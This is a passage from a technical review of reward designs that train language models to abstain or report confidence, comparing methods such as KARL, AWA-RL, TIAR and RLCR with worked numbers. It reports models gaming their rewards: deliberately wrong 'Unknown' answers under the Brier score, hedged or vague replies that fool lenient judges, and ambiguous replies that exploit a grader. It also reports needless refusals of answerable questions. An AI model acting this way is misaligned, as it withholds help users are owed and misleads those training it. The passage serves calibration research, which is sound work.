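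An answering threshold could turn a moderate difference in accuracy into a much larger difference in how many right answers users get. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of correctly answering each question about a well-documented region and a 45% chance for a less-documented one. If it always answers, users get an average of 80 right answers per hundred questions about the first region and 45 about the second. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the threshold is 50%, so a model that follows it answers every question about the first region and none about the second. Per hundred questions, users asking about the second region avoid 55 errors but lose all 45 right answers.

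None of these abstentions is needless under the rule. The model knows less about the second region, and a lower penalty would give users there more right answers but also more errors. Giving the model better training data or documents to consult would help them more.

Over-abstention would add another inequality if the model declined questions about the second region that it could answer reliably. This is plausible because, in experiments by Che and colleagues, penalties on hard questions made a model stop answering easy ones. If the hard questions in a training set come mostly from one region or language, a model might learn to treat the subject itself as a reason to decline, even when the question is simple.

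To test whether over-abstention is worse for some languages or regions than others, researchers could first make a model answer every question to measure its accuracy, then let it abstain and compare abstention rates on questions it is equally likely to get right. A higher rate for one language or region would be evidence of unequal over-abstention. Overall abstention rates can't provide that evidence, because they would vary with accuracy even if the model followed its confidence threshold perfectly.

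## Can a reward be designed to charge for needless declining?

Most of the rewards described so far give the same score to every "I don't know", whether the model had a 90% chance of being right or almost none. Several research groups have instead made the score depend on the question, so that the model loses points, or at least earns fewer, for abstaining on a question it could have answered. Their designs differ mainly in how they identify those questions.

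### A charge on answerable questions

*Abstain-R1* uses training questions that are known to be answerable or unanswerable because of how they were written. One unanswerable problem is to find x² + y without being given y. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" loses c points. On an unanswerable question, an answer earns 0 and an abstention earns 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model also names what is missing.

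The study trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with three values of c. The table's shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates.

| Charge c | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
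| 0.5 | 57.1% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Without a charge, the false-abstention rate nearly doubled. With a charge of 1, the model answered about 16 more of every hundred answerable questions than with no charge, and about 70% of those extra answers were right. But it also answered 14 more of every hundred unanswerable questions. If each error loses 1 point, the charge adds 6.4 points per hundred answerable questions and subtracts 14.3 per hundred unanswerable ones, so it helps only if fewer than about 31% of questions are unanswerable.

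The charge has this side effect because the model often can't tell the two kinds of question apart. Let q be the probability that a question is answerable, p the model's chance of getting it right if it is, and s the average credit for declining an unanswerable one. Answering earns qp on average and abstaining earns (1 − q)s − qc, so answering is better when

q > s/(s + p + c).

If s is 1 and p is 0.5, the model should answer when q is above 67% with no charge, and above 40% with a charge of 1. The charge makes the model more willing to answer, but doesn't by itself make it better at recognising which questions have answers.

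Raising the charge from 0.5 to 1 made much less difference than introducing it. This may be partly because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division gives the same ratings for any positive charge and no ratings when the charge is zero.

The credit for naming what is missing makes an abstention more useful, because a user who learns that y is undefined can supply its value. The credit had a modest effect, raising the share of unanswerable questions in which the model named what was missing from 50.2% to 55.1%. The fine-tuning before reinforcement learning mattered far more, since the share was 8.5% without it.

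The main weakness of this design is that its labels show whether a question has an answer but not whether the model can find it. On a complete problem that is too hard for the model, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point, so guessing always scores better. When trained without unanswerable questions, the study's model declined only 0.5% of the answerable test questions and 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

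### Setting the reward from past success

Zhang and colleagues set a separate abstention reward for each question in a method called AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning). They first run a version of the search agent that doesn't abstain on every training question and estimate its success rate p, treating any rate below 5% as 5%. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention starts from

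r = 1 − p^γ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor.

If the agent gets a question right 30% of the time, answering earns 0.3 on average. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the agent should decline. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only 1 − 0.3^0.2 ≈ 0.21, so the agent should answer. The lower γ reduces the answering threshold from 50% to about 25% accuracy.

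A second adjustment depends on how often the agent abstains during training. The expected abstention rate for a batch of questions is 1 minus the average of p^γ. If the agent abstains more than that, the reward for every abstention in the batch falls, reaching −1 if the agent declines everything. Suppose the expected rate is 30% and the actual rate is 65%, which is halfway from 30% to 100%. The reward of 0.21 then moves halfway to −1, so each abstention earns about −0.39. If the agent abstains less than expected, the reward rises instead.

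This correction can stop a runaway collapse, but it can also reward needless abstentions. If the agent has a 70% chance of being right on every question in a batch, an ideal test-taker would answer them all. But with γ = 1, the expected abstention rate is 30%. If the agent never abstains, the reward for abstaining rises to 1, which is more than an answer earns on average. With γ = 0.2, the expected rate is about 7%, so the distortion is smaller.

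The next table compares per-question rewards with fixed ones for agents that had already learned to search. The shares of wrong answers are again calculated.

| Abstention reward | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Per question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
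| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| Per question, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

With γ = 0.2, precision rose from 0.559 to 0.662 while accuracy fell from 0.552 to 0.529. Users lost about 2 right answers and avoided 16 wrong ones per hundred questions. With the fixed reward of 0.2, which sets a similar threshold, users avoided about as many wrong answers but lost more than 6 right ones. This advantage disappears at more cautious settings, where the agent trained with γ = 1 gave about 2 more right answers than the agent with a fixed reward of 0.6, but also about 2 more wrong ones.

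The method helped most with agents trained from scratch, which had declined almost everything when given even a small fixed reward for abstaining. With γ = 0.2, such an agent declined 24.6% of the questions and got 45.9% right, compared with 49.3% right when it earned nothing for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues introduced the per-question reward and the batch correction together, so the results don't show which one kept the agent from declining almost everything. The method also requires an extra pass over the training questions, and developers have to find a good value of γ by trial and error.

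### Labels that don't keep up with the model

A success rate measured before training can become outdated as the model learns. Wei and colleagues think this explains why adding fixed labels to their rewards didn't help. As in their version of R-Tuning, they labeled a question unknown if none of 256 sampled responses was right. One version of the ternary reward then gave a full point for abstaining on unknown questions and still gave nothing for abstaining on known ones. Averaged over four question sets, the net score at a penalty of 1 was 23.2 with the labels and 25.6 without them.

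That version only adds a bonus for justified abstentions. Another version penalizes needless ones. It adds the labels to a right-or-wrong reward, so abstaining on a known question loses a point, just as an error does. The table shows all three on CRAG's factual questions, with the shares of right and declined answers calculated from the published scores.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
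| Ternary | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Ternary with labels | 54.6% | 21.9% | 23.5% |
| Right-or-wrong with labels | 58.0% | 30.6% | 11.4% |

Adding a penalty for needless declining to the plain ternary reward led the model to answer about 13 more questions per hundred, but only 1.4 more correctly. The labelling rule may have contributed, because it counts a question as known if the model gets it right at least once in 256 attempts. A question that the model gets right only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of being labelled known, and the model then loses a point whenever it declines to answer.

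Gao and colleagues replace the fixed labels with a test that they repeat throughout training. In their method, KARL, a question counts as solvable if at least one of the eight responses in the current group is right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. An abstention loses 1 if the question counts as solvable and earns 1 otherwise. *REIN* (2026) describes a similar rule, in which one failed attempt doesn't justify abstaining if another attempt at the same question succeeded.

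KARL's reward implies a threshold that depends on how many responses attempt the question. Suppose k of them do, each with probability p of being right, and the rest abstain. If some attempts are right, the push towards answering is proportional to the number of right answers, which is kp on average. If all k fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k, the push towards abstaining is proportional to k. On average, training therefore favours answering when

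p > (1 − p)^k.

The threshold is 50% with one attempt, 38% with two and 22% with six. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these figures by only a few percentage points.) The reward therefore encourages a model that attempts most questions to answer even when it is usually wrong. The threshold rises as the model abstains more, because fewer attempts remain to show that it could have answered.

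KARL also splits training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a right-or-wrong reward that gives zero for both errors and abstentions, so groups containing only errors and abstentions don't push the model towards abstaining. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward. The next table shows how many more right and wrong answers per hundred questions the resulting models gave than models trained with the plain ternary reward.

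| Model | Questions | Extra right | Extra wrong | Share of extra answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | NaturalQuestions (training subject) | 7.8 | 5.2 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 6.5 | 2.3 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ (biomedical) | 18.7 | 5.5 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NaturalQuestions (training subject) | 14.4 | 19.1 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 12.5 | 8.8 | 59% |
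| Qwen2.5 7B | BioASQ (biomedical) | 17.8 | 14.8 | 55% |

With a penalty of 1 per error, five of the six changes raise the net score. Llama gained most on biomedical questions, which it hadn't trained on. On NaturalQuestions, Qwen's extra answers were wrong more often than right, as one would expect with a threshold well below 50%, and its net score fell from 6.8 to 2.1. With a penalty of 3 per error, the plain ternary reward would be the better choice in four of the six cases, and the two models would be about level in one other.

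Most of the improvement came from KARL's two-stage training rather than from its penalty for needless declining. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama with KARL's reward on every question from the start, it got 36.0% of NaturalQuestions right and declined 50.0%, much like the model trained with the plain ternary reward (34.9% and 53.6%). With both stages, it got 42.7% right and declined 40.6%. The model apparently needed a period when it could attempt questions without being drawn into abstaining.

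### Charging after the group has been scored

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the success rate within each group instead of asking whether any response was right. If p is the share of attempts that were right, they derive an abstention reward of

r = 1 − 2p.

An abstention scores 1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded, and -1 if all succeeded. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the threshold for answering stays at 50%, but the incentive to answer above it and abstain below it doubles.

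Putting this value straight into GRPO weakens the reinforcement of rare correct answers, because every response's rating depends on the group average. Suppose a group contains one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. With the ordinary ternary reward, the right answer gets a rating of 2.12. Raising the abstention reward to 0.67, as the formula prescribes, lowers that rating to 1.54. In a test of this version, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate the ordinary ratings first and then add 1 − 2p to the abstentions' ratings only.

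This protects right answers but can worsen the problem that Gao and colleagues blame for early collapses. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, the rating of each abstention rises from 1.73 to 2.73. In a group of four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the rating falls only from −0.30 to −0.63. If all eight responses abstain, the method has no effect because it has no attempts to calculate p from.

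The reported gains are small. On AbstentionBench, the adjustment improved the harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall on 17 of 31 datasets, but chance alone would produce a result at least this good more than a third of the time. Average accuracy was almost unchanged. Pan and colleagues ran each version only once. Both measures collapsed when they added 0.3 times the adjustment, yet adding all of it worked best, which suggests that results may vary considerably between runs.

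Pan and colleagues contrast their method with one that asks the user for a risk score t between 0 and 1 and gives a reward of 2t − 1 for abstaining. With an error penalty of 1, the confidence threshold for answering equals t. The reward therefore reflects how much a mistake matters to the user, which a success rate can't measure.

### Scoring confidence answer by answer

If a model replies only "I don't know", the response doesn't show whether it could have answered. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, avoid this by having the model always write an answer and then mark it "sure" or "unsure". They count "unsure" as an abstention, so a system can discard the answer.

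The method samples ten answers to each question and uses a small language model to group those that mean the same thing. An answer earns the confidence reward if it belongs to a group of at least five and the model marks it "sure", or if it belongs to a smaller group and the model marks it "unsure". Suppose six of the ten answers date a bridge to 1874, three to 1876 and one to 1890. The model should mark the first six "sure" and the other four "unsure". Any right answer also earns an accuracy reward, even if the model marks it "unsure", so training still encourages the model to try questions it is unsure about.

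An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on simple facts and tested it on other question sets. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68.4% to 61.7%, compared with 26.3% after R-Tuning and 47.3% for another model trained by reinforcement learning with a single uncertainty label for each question. Judging each answer separately therefore seems to have prevented many needless abstentions. But the accuracy of An and Xu's model on NaturalQuestions fell from 37.1% to 21.7%, so it still gave up many right answers there.

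Agreement between answers is also an imperfect sign of knowledge. If eight of the ten repeat the same misconception, all eight earn the confidence reward for saying "sure". A model can also earn it by giving scattered answers and calling them all "unsure". When An and Xu removed the accuracy reward, the model did almost that and abstained on nearly every question.

### When the answer must come from documents

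An assistant that answers from supplied documents should decline when those documents lack the evidence it needs. Developers can create such cases by removing the relevant documents, and can then reliably label declining as correct without estimating what the model knows. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for appropriate refusals with rewards for correct answers and supporting citations.

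Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained Llama 3.2 3B in this way. When the evidence was missing, the correct reply was a fixed refusal. A correct reply earned a bonus and any other reply lost the same amount, so a needless refusal cost as much as a wrong answer. They also tried adding a relevance reward,

relevance of the model's reasoning − relevance of the best single document,

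with a separate ranking model scoring how relevant each text is to the question. This is meant to reward reasoning that combines several documents. The table shows how often each version refused when the evidence was present.

| Questions | Before training | Without relevance reward | With relevance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeerQA (training subject) | 7.5% | 11.4% | 8.8% |
| BioASQ | 12.3% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
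| PubMedQA | 10.8% | 40.6% | 31.6% |
| StrategyQA | 9.2% | 64.2% | 54.6% |
| Average | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |

When the evidence was missing, the two trained versions correctly refused 94.6% and 90.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% before training. But needless refusals roughly tripled, even though training had penalized each one as heavily as an error. They hardly increased on the training subject but rose steeply on StrategyQA, whose documents often don't state the evidence directly. A test on BeerQA alone would have missed most of the increase.

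A symmetrical penalty can still favour refusal, because a refusal earns the bonus whenever the evidence is missing, while an answer earns it only if the evidence is present and the model uses it correctly. If the model gets half of its answers right when it has the evidence, answering has the higher expected reward only when the evidence is at least 67% likely to be there. *GRACE* (2026) trains a model to answer from documents and to judge whether they are sufficient, and warns that rewarding only final outcomes can distort that judgement.

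### How many attempts show what a model knows?

A penalty for needless declining depends on an accurate estimate of what the model could have answered. Too few attempts make a model look less capable than it is. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly will fail all of four attempts 41% of the time and all of eight attempts 17% of the time. When Gao and colleagues reduced KARL's groups from eight responses to four, Llama's accuracy on NaturalQuestions fell from 42.7% to 32.2%, and its abstentions rose from 40.6% to 56.8%. Groups of 16 did no better than groups of eight.

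More attempts can also make lucky guesses look like knowledge, as with the labels based on 256 responses. The problem is worse on multiple-choice tests. Eight blind guesses on a four-option question include at least one right answer 90% of the time, so KARL's rule would nearly always penalize the model for admitting that it didn't know. A success rate, such as the one Pan and colleagues use, is less affected by one lucky guess, but it is noisy when there are few attempts. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and makes six attempts, fewer than half will succeed about 18% of the time, and the reward would then encourage it to abstain on a question it should answer.

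How harshly a reward penalizes abstention also depends on the training questions. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, nearly every abstention in training would have lost a point. The trained model declined only 0.5% of NaturalQuestions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on hard questions, which Llama got right about 10% of the time, produced almost the same results as training on the standard mixture. The training set therefore needs enough questions on which abstaining is the better choice, or the penalty teaches the model to guess.

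Even a good estimate of the model's ability doesn't help if the marking program misclassifies its replies. Gao and colleagues found that when a language model alone decided whether a reply was right, wrong or an abstention, training encouraged ambiguous replies that could pass as right if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. They now search each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" first, and use the language model to judge only the rest. This closes the loophole, but a reply that gives the right answer and then adds "I don't know the exact details" would also count as an abstention and, under KARL's reward, could lose a point.

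## Can an assistant answer and state its doubt instead of declining?

Most of the rewards described so far let a model choose "I don't know" during training, so developers have to judge whether it could have answered. Another approach requires the model to answer every question and add a confidence report, here a number from 0 to 1 that gives its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Abstention happens only after training, when answers with confidence below a threshold are hidden from users.

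Suppose an assistant answers that a railway station opened in 1874 and reports 80% confidence. A quiz app might show the date, a travel guide might show it with a warning, and a land registry that requires 95% confidence might withhold it. All three could use the same model, and any of them could change its threshold without retraining the model.

This also makes over-abstention easier to measure, because a withheld answer still exists and a tester can mark it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires the share of right answers among those withheld at a threshold of t to be below t. If 85% of the answers withheld at a threshold of 75% are right, the system is withholding too much.

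### How the Brier score rewards accurate reports

The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome. Let c be the report, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is (y − c)², so developers can use 1 − (y − c)² as a reward. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

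Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when c = p. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Reported confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if the true probability is always the single best report. The Brier score has this property because it squares the difference between c and y. If the penalty were the plain difference and the true probability were 0.7, the average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the model would do best by claiming certainty.

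Wu and colleagues show how the Brier score relates to the penalties discussed earlier. Take the ternary reward mentioned earlier, with an error penalty of 1, 2t − 1 points for abstaining and an answering threshold of t. Suppose the system abstains whenever the report c is below t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

2cy − c² = y − (y − c)².

This is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. Training on it therefore amounts to training for every threshold at once.

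Wu and colleagues had first tried a more direct method, in which they stated a random threshold in each training prompt and let the model abstain. In those preliminary runs, the abstention rate hardly changed with the stated threshold. The model declined too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

A developer who has already chosen a threshold might want to score only the confidence reports above it. Che and colleagues simulated this by giving every report below the threshold the same score. With a threshold of 0.750, the learned confidence slid to 0.7499 in one setting and stayed there, because the reward did not distinguish one low report from another. The deployed system never did better with this change than with the full Brier score.

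### How a model can gain by answering worse

The Brier score rewards accurate reports of confidence, but it doesn't reliably reward right answers. If a model accurately reports its chance p of being right, its average reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average, but it would earn the full 1 point by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

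A small loss of accuracy raises the reward when accuracy is below 50% and lowers it when accuracy is above 50%, but even then the model gets a higher reward by deliberately failing. A model that is right 90% of the time gets 0.91, compared with 1 for a certain error with a confidence of 0. A model can easily guarantee an error by writing "Unknown" in the answer field, so abstention can return even though the training rules forbid it.

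The remedy is to add α points for a right answer. With accurate reports, the average reward becomes

1 − p(1 − p) + αp = 1 + (α − 1)p + p².

| Chance of being right | No correctness reward | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.36 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

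With α = 0.5, an answer that is sure to be wrong still earns a higher reward than an honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of being right. With α = 1 or 2, the reward always rises with accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether α = 1 is enough. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses that weight in its method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), and proves that the model scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability. Che and colleagues want α above 1, because at 1 the incentive to improve vanishes as accuracy approaches zero. Raising accuracy from 0% to 5% adds 0.0025 points when α = 1, but 0.0525 when α = 2.

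### Evidence that models exploit the score

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested several of these rewards on a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The table shows the share of correct answers after training. The document questions come from a version of HotpotQA from which the researchers randomly removed two sources, sometimes including ones the model needed. BigMath and DeepMath are collections of mathematics problems.

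| Reward | Documents, easy | Documents, medium | Documents, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score, α = 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Brier score, α = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |

When trained with the Brier score alone, the model almost completely stopped giving right answers, even on BigMath's easy questions, which it got 95% right when trained for correctness only. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

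With α = 0.5, the model was more selective. Its accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy document questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as expected if it gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. But the incentive didn't always have this effect. On DeepMath the model gave up entirely, while on the hard BigMath questions its accuracy barely fell, even though it was right less than a third of the time.

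With α = 1, accuracy on every question set stayed within about two percentage points of the accuracy from training for correctness alone. That supports Damani and colleagues' choice, at least for this model. Tan and colleagues didn't test a larger weight on the Brier score, so their results can't show whether one would work better.

Their results also suggest that a proof about incentives doesn't guarantee good results in training. They tested a hybrid of the Brier score and a logarithmic score that, in theory, always rewards greater accuracy. On DeepMath, training with it still led to a share of right answers 13 to 20 percentage points lower than training for correctness alone. At a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt under the hybrid earns only 0.05 points more than an answer sure to be wrong, compared with 0.09 for the Brier score with α = 1. The weaker incentive might explain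 the loss, though the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

### Keeping the model answering

Che and colleagues tested confidence reports on the same mix of easy and hard questions that had made their models stop answering. They required an answer to every question, set α to 2 and trained a small added component to estimate confidence from the model's activations. To calculate coverage, they counted an answer as shown if its confidence was above 82%, the threshold for answering under their error penalty of 4.5.

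In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from about 43% to 69%. The starting coverage was poor because the threshold would have withheld over half of the model's answers to questions it got right more than 90% of the time. A shorter run with a different optimiser reached only about 60% coverage. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, coverage started at 42%, passed 80% by step 631 and ended at 98%, with 94% accuracy.

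These runs avoided the collapse, but they are weaker evidence that reported confidence differed between right and wrong answers. A model that gets 68.5% of its answers right and reports 0.685 every time would have an average Brier penalty of 0.685 × 0.315, or about 0.216. The 1.5-billion-parameter runs ended with 68.5% accuracy and a penalty of about 0.22. For the larger model, the same calculation gives 0.055, and the measured penalty was 0.052. If accuracy and penalty were measured on the same questions, the trained reports were hardly more informative than one constant number.

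Confidence reports worked much as intended in the simulations where models that could abstain had stopped answering. With the best signal for recognising easy questions, the model answered 44.2% of all questions, close to the ideal 46.9%. With the weakest signal, even an ideal test-taker would have answered only 3.5%, so confidence reports can't get a model answering many questions again when it has little information about which of its answers are right.

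### What RLCR adds

In RLCR, the model writes its confidence in words and numbers after reasoning about the question. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question. They compared this model with a copy trained only for correctness.

The calibration error in the table is the average gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy after the reports are sorted into groups. The ranking score is the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last three columns average the results on six other question sets.

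| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Ranking score | Other sets: right | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR made the model's stated confidence far more accurate and lowered answer accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model trained only for correctness seems to have given almost every answer with near-100% confidence, since its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers.

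A calibration error of 0.03 is low, but a model can also achieve a low error by reporting the same confidence for every answer. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always reported that figure would have a Brier penalty of 0.235. RLCR's penalty was 0.21, so its reports carried only a little information about which answers were right. A ranking score of 0.69 also means that if one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the wrong one would have the higher confidence almost a third of the time.

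On the other question sets, the average calibration error was still 0.21. On a new subject, a threshold of 80% could therefore show answers whose chance of being correct is well below 80%, or withhold answers whose chance is well above it. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Fine-tuning the model on example discussions of uncertainty before RLCR improved its calibration further, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

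### Flagging one step instead of withholding an answer

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with the same combination of correctness and Brier score, then tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The model got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% for a copy trained for correctness alone. Its ranking score was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025.

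The researchers also measure how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves, averaged over all thresholds. The small model gained far more than GPT-5 by this measure, 0.80 against 0.21 on a logarithmic scale. But GPT-5 started with 68% accuracy, and a calculation from the published figures still puts it ahead, with an average of about 2.6 right answers shown for every wrong one, against about 1.5 for the small model. The small model's better confidence reports therefore made up for only part of the difference in ability.

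The same model did much worse on SimpleQA's factual questions, which it hadn't trained on. It got only 5.8% right and had a calibration error of 0.46. Wu and colleagues point out that this error is comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45, but GPT-5's was 0.10. With a confidence threshold of 50%, the small model would have shown between 40 and 46 wrong answers per hundred questions, about half as many as before training. But withholding was the better choice for 94% of the questions, and following the model's reported confidence led to the better choice for only 54%.

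In another version, the model divides its solution into claims, states its confidence in each, and briefly explains any doubt. The interface highlights claims that fall below the user's confidence threshold but doesn't remove them, because the rest of the solution might not make sense without them. The user can then check a doubtful step and still have the whole solution.

Training this version is difficult because the data label only the final answer as right or wrong. Wu and colleagues tried multiplying the claims' confidences to get a confidence for the whole solution. Ten claims at 80% each give the solution 11%, which may be about right even if 80% is too high for the faulty steps. Using the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to identify the weakest step. That raised the ranking score for individual claims from 0.62 before training to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication.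 The labels for whether each claim was correct came from GPT-5, so these scores also depend on how accurate those labels are.

Even the better version had a calibration error of 0.26 on individual claims. The model also divides its own solution into claims, and in one printed example it put the entire derivation and the final answer in the first of three claims, with a confidence of 1. If that derivation had contained an error, flagging the claim would not have shown the user which step to check.

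### A trained refusal or a reported confidence?

Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a model to abstain under a fixed error penalty, with an RLCR-style model that states its confidence in each answer. They withheld the RLCR-style model's answers when its confidence was below the threshold for each penalty. The two methods did about equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher with any penalty, especially a high one. Advocates of Reinforced Hesitation argue that a model shouldn't have to learn a probability for every answer when the developer only needs it to decide whether to answer at one threshold.

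How the Brier score weighs errors may explain part of this advantage. With an error penalty of 10, an answer with an 85% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average, so the system should withhold it. If the model reports 0.95, the system shows the answer, but this error adds only (0.95 − 0.85)² = 0.01 to the average Brier penalty. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while training with a penalty of 10 gives the model a strong signal about the threshold that matters at that penalty.

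When Wu and colleagues used a different score that puts more weight on extreme thresholds, the average improvement in the ratio of right to wrong answers on BeyondAIME rose from 0.80 to 1.10. But the ranking score fell from 0.90 to 0.85, so the reports became somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The results from Mohamadi and colleagues don't directly contradict those from Che and colleagues, because the experiments differed in several ways.

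| | Che and colleagues | Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | Qwen3.5, 4B |
| Questions | Short factual questions, four-fifths of them hard | Competition mathematics, about 88% right |
| Training method | Compares each response with the average of the others in its group | GRPO without division by the standard deviation |
| Source of the confidence | Activations, read before the model answers | A stated number |
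| When the model could abstain | Before answering, by its first token | After reasoning, in its final answer |

Neither training method divides rewards by the standard deviation, so that distortion can't explain the disagreement. The mix of questions is a more likely cause. Collapse requires average accuracy to be below the answering threshold. The mathematics model's accuracy was 88%, which was below the 91% threshold for a penalty of 10 but above the thresholds for penalties of 1, 2 and 5. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore compared the methods mostly where trained refusals should be safe from collapse, while Che and colleagues deliberately chose questions that would make trained refusals fail.

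Reinforced Hesitation used a separately trained model for each penalty, whereas a single RLCR-style model had to cover every penalty. A developer who can maintain several models and knows which penalty applies may prefer trained refusals. A developer whose users have different needs has more reason to have the assistant answer and state its confidence.

### Hedging, vague answers and missing detail

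A model that must answer every question can still be unhelpful if it states the same confidence each time. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, but reports 60% on all of them. A system that shows only answers with at least 75% confidence would then withhold everything. For every hundred questions, that would include about 45 right answers from the half that the model could have identified as reliable.

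The Brier score discourages this kind of blanket hedging. Reporting the same confidence on every question has an average penalty of 0.24, while reporting 90% and 30% on the appropriate questions has an average penalty of 0.15. But the score can only reward distinctions the model learns to make.

The score also doesn't penalize a model for attaching a warning to every answer. A model that reports 95% confidence in an answer earns the same reward whether or not it adds that it may be mistaken and that the user should consult an expert. Users may learn to ignore such warnings, even on answers that are doubtful.

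A lenient judge can encourage hedged text. Suppose the judge is a language model that credits one in ten wrong answers because they contain a caveat. An answer with a 20% chance of being right then has a 28% chance of being marked right. With α = 2, an assistant that accurately reports its chance of being marked right earns an average reward of 1.36 instead of 1.24, so it can earn more by adding caveats even though it knows nothing more.

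Vague answers create a similar problem. Suppose a model is 60% sure that a bridge opened in 1874 and 90% sure that it opened in the 1870s. If the marker accepts either answer, the exact year earns 1.96 points on average and the decade earns 2.71. The reward for correctness, which discourages deliberate errors, also encourages the model to leave out the exact year in this case. For some users the decade is a better answer than a doubtful date, but someone who needs the year loses a useful guess.

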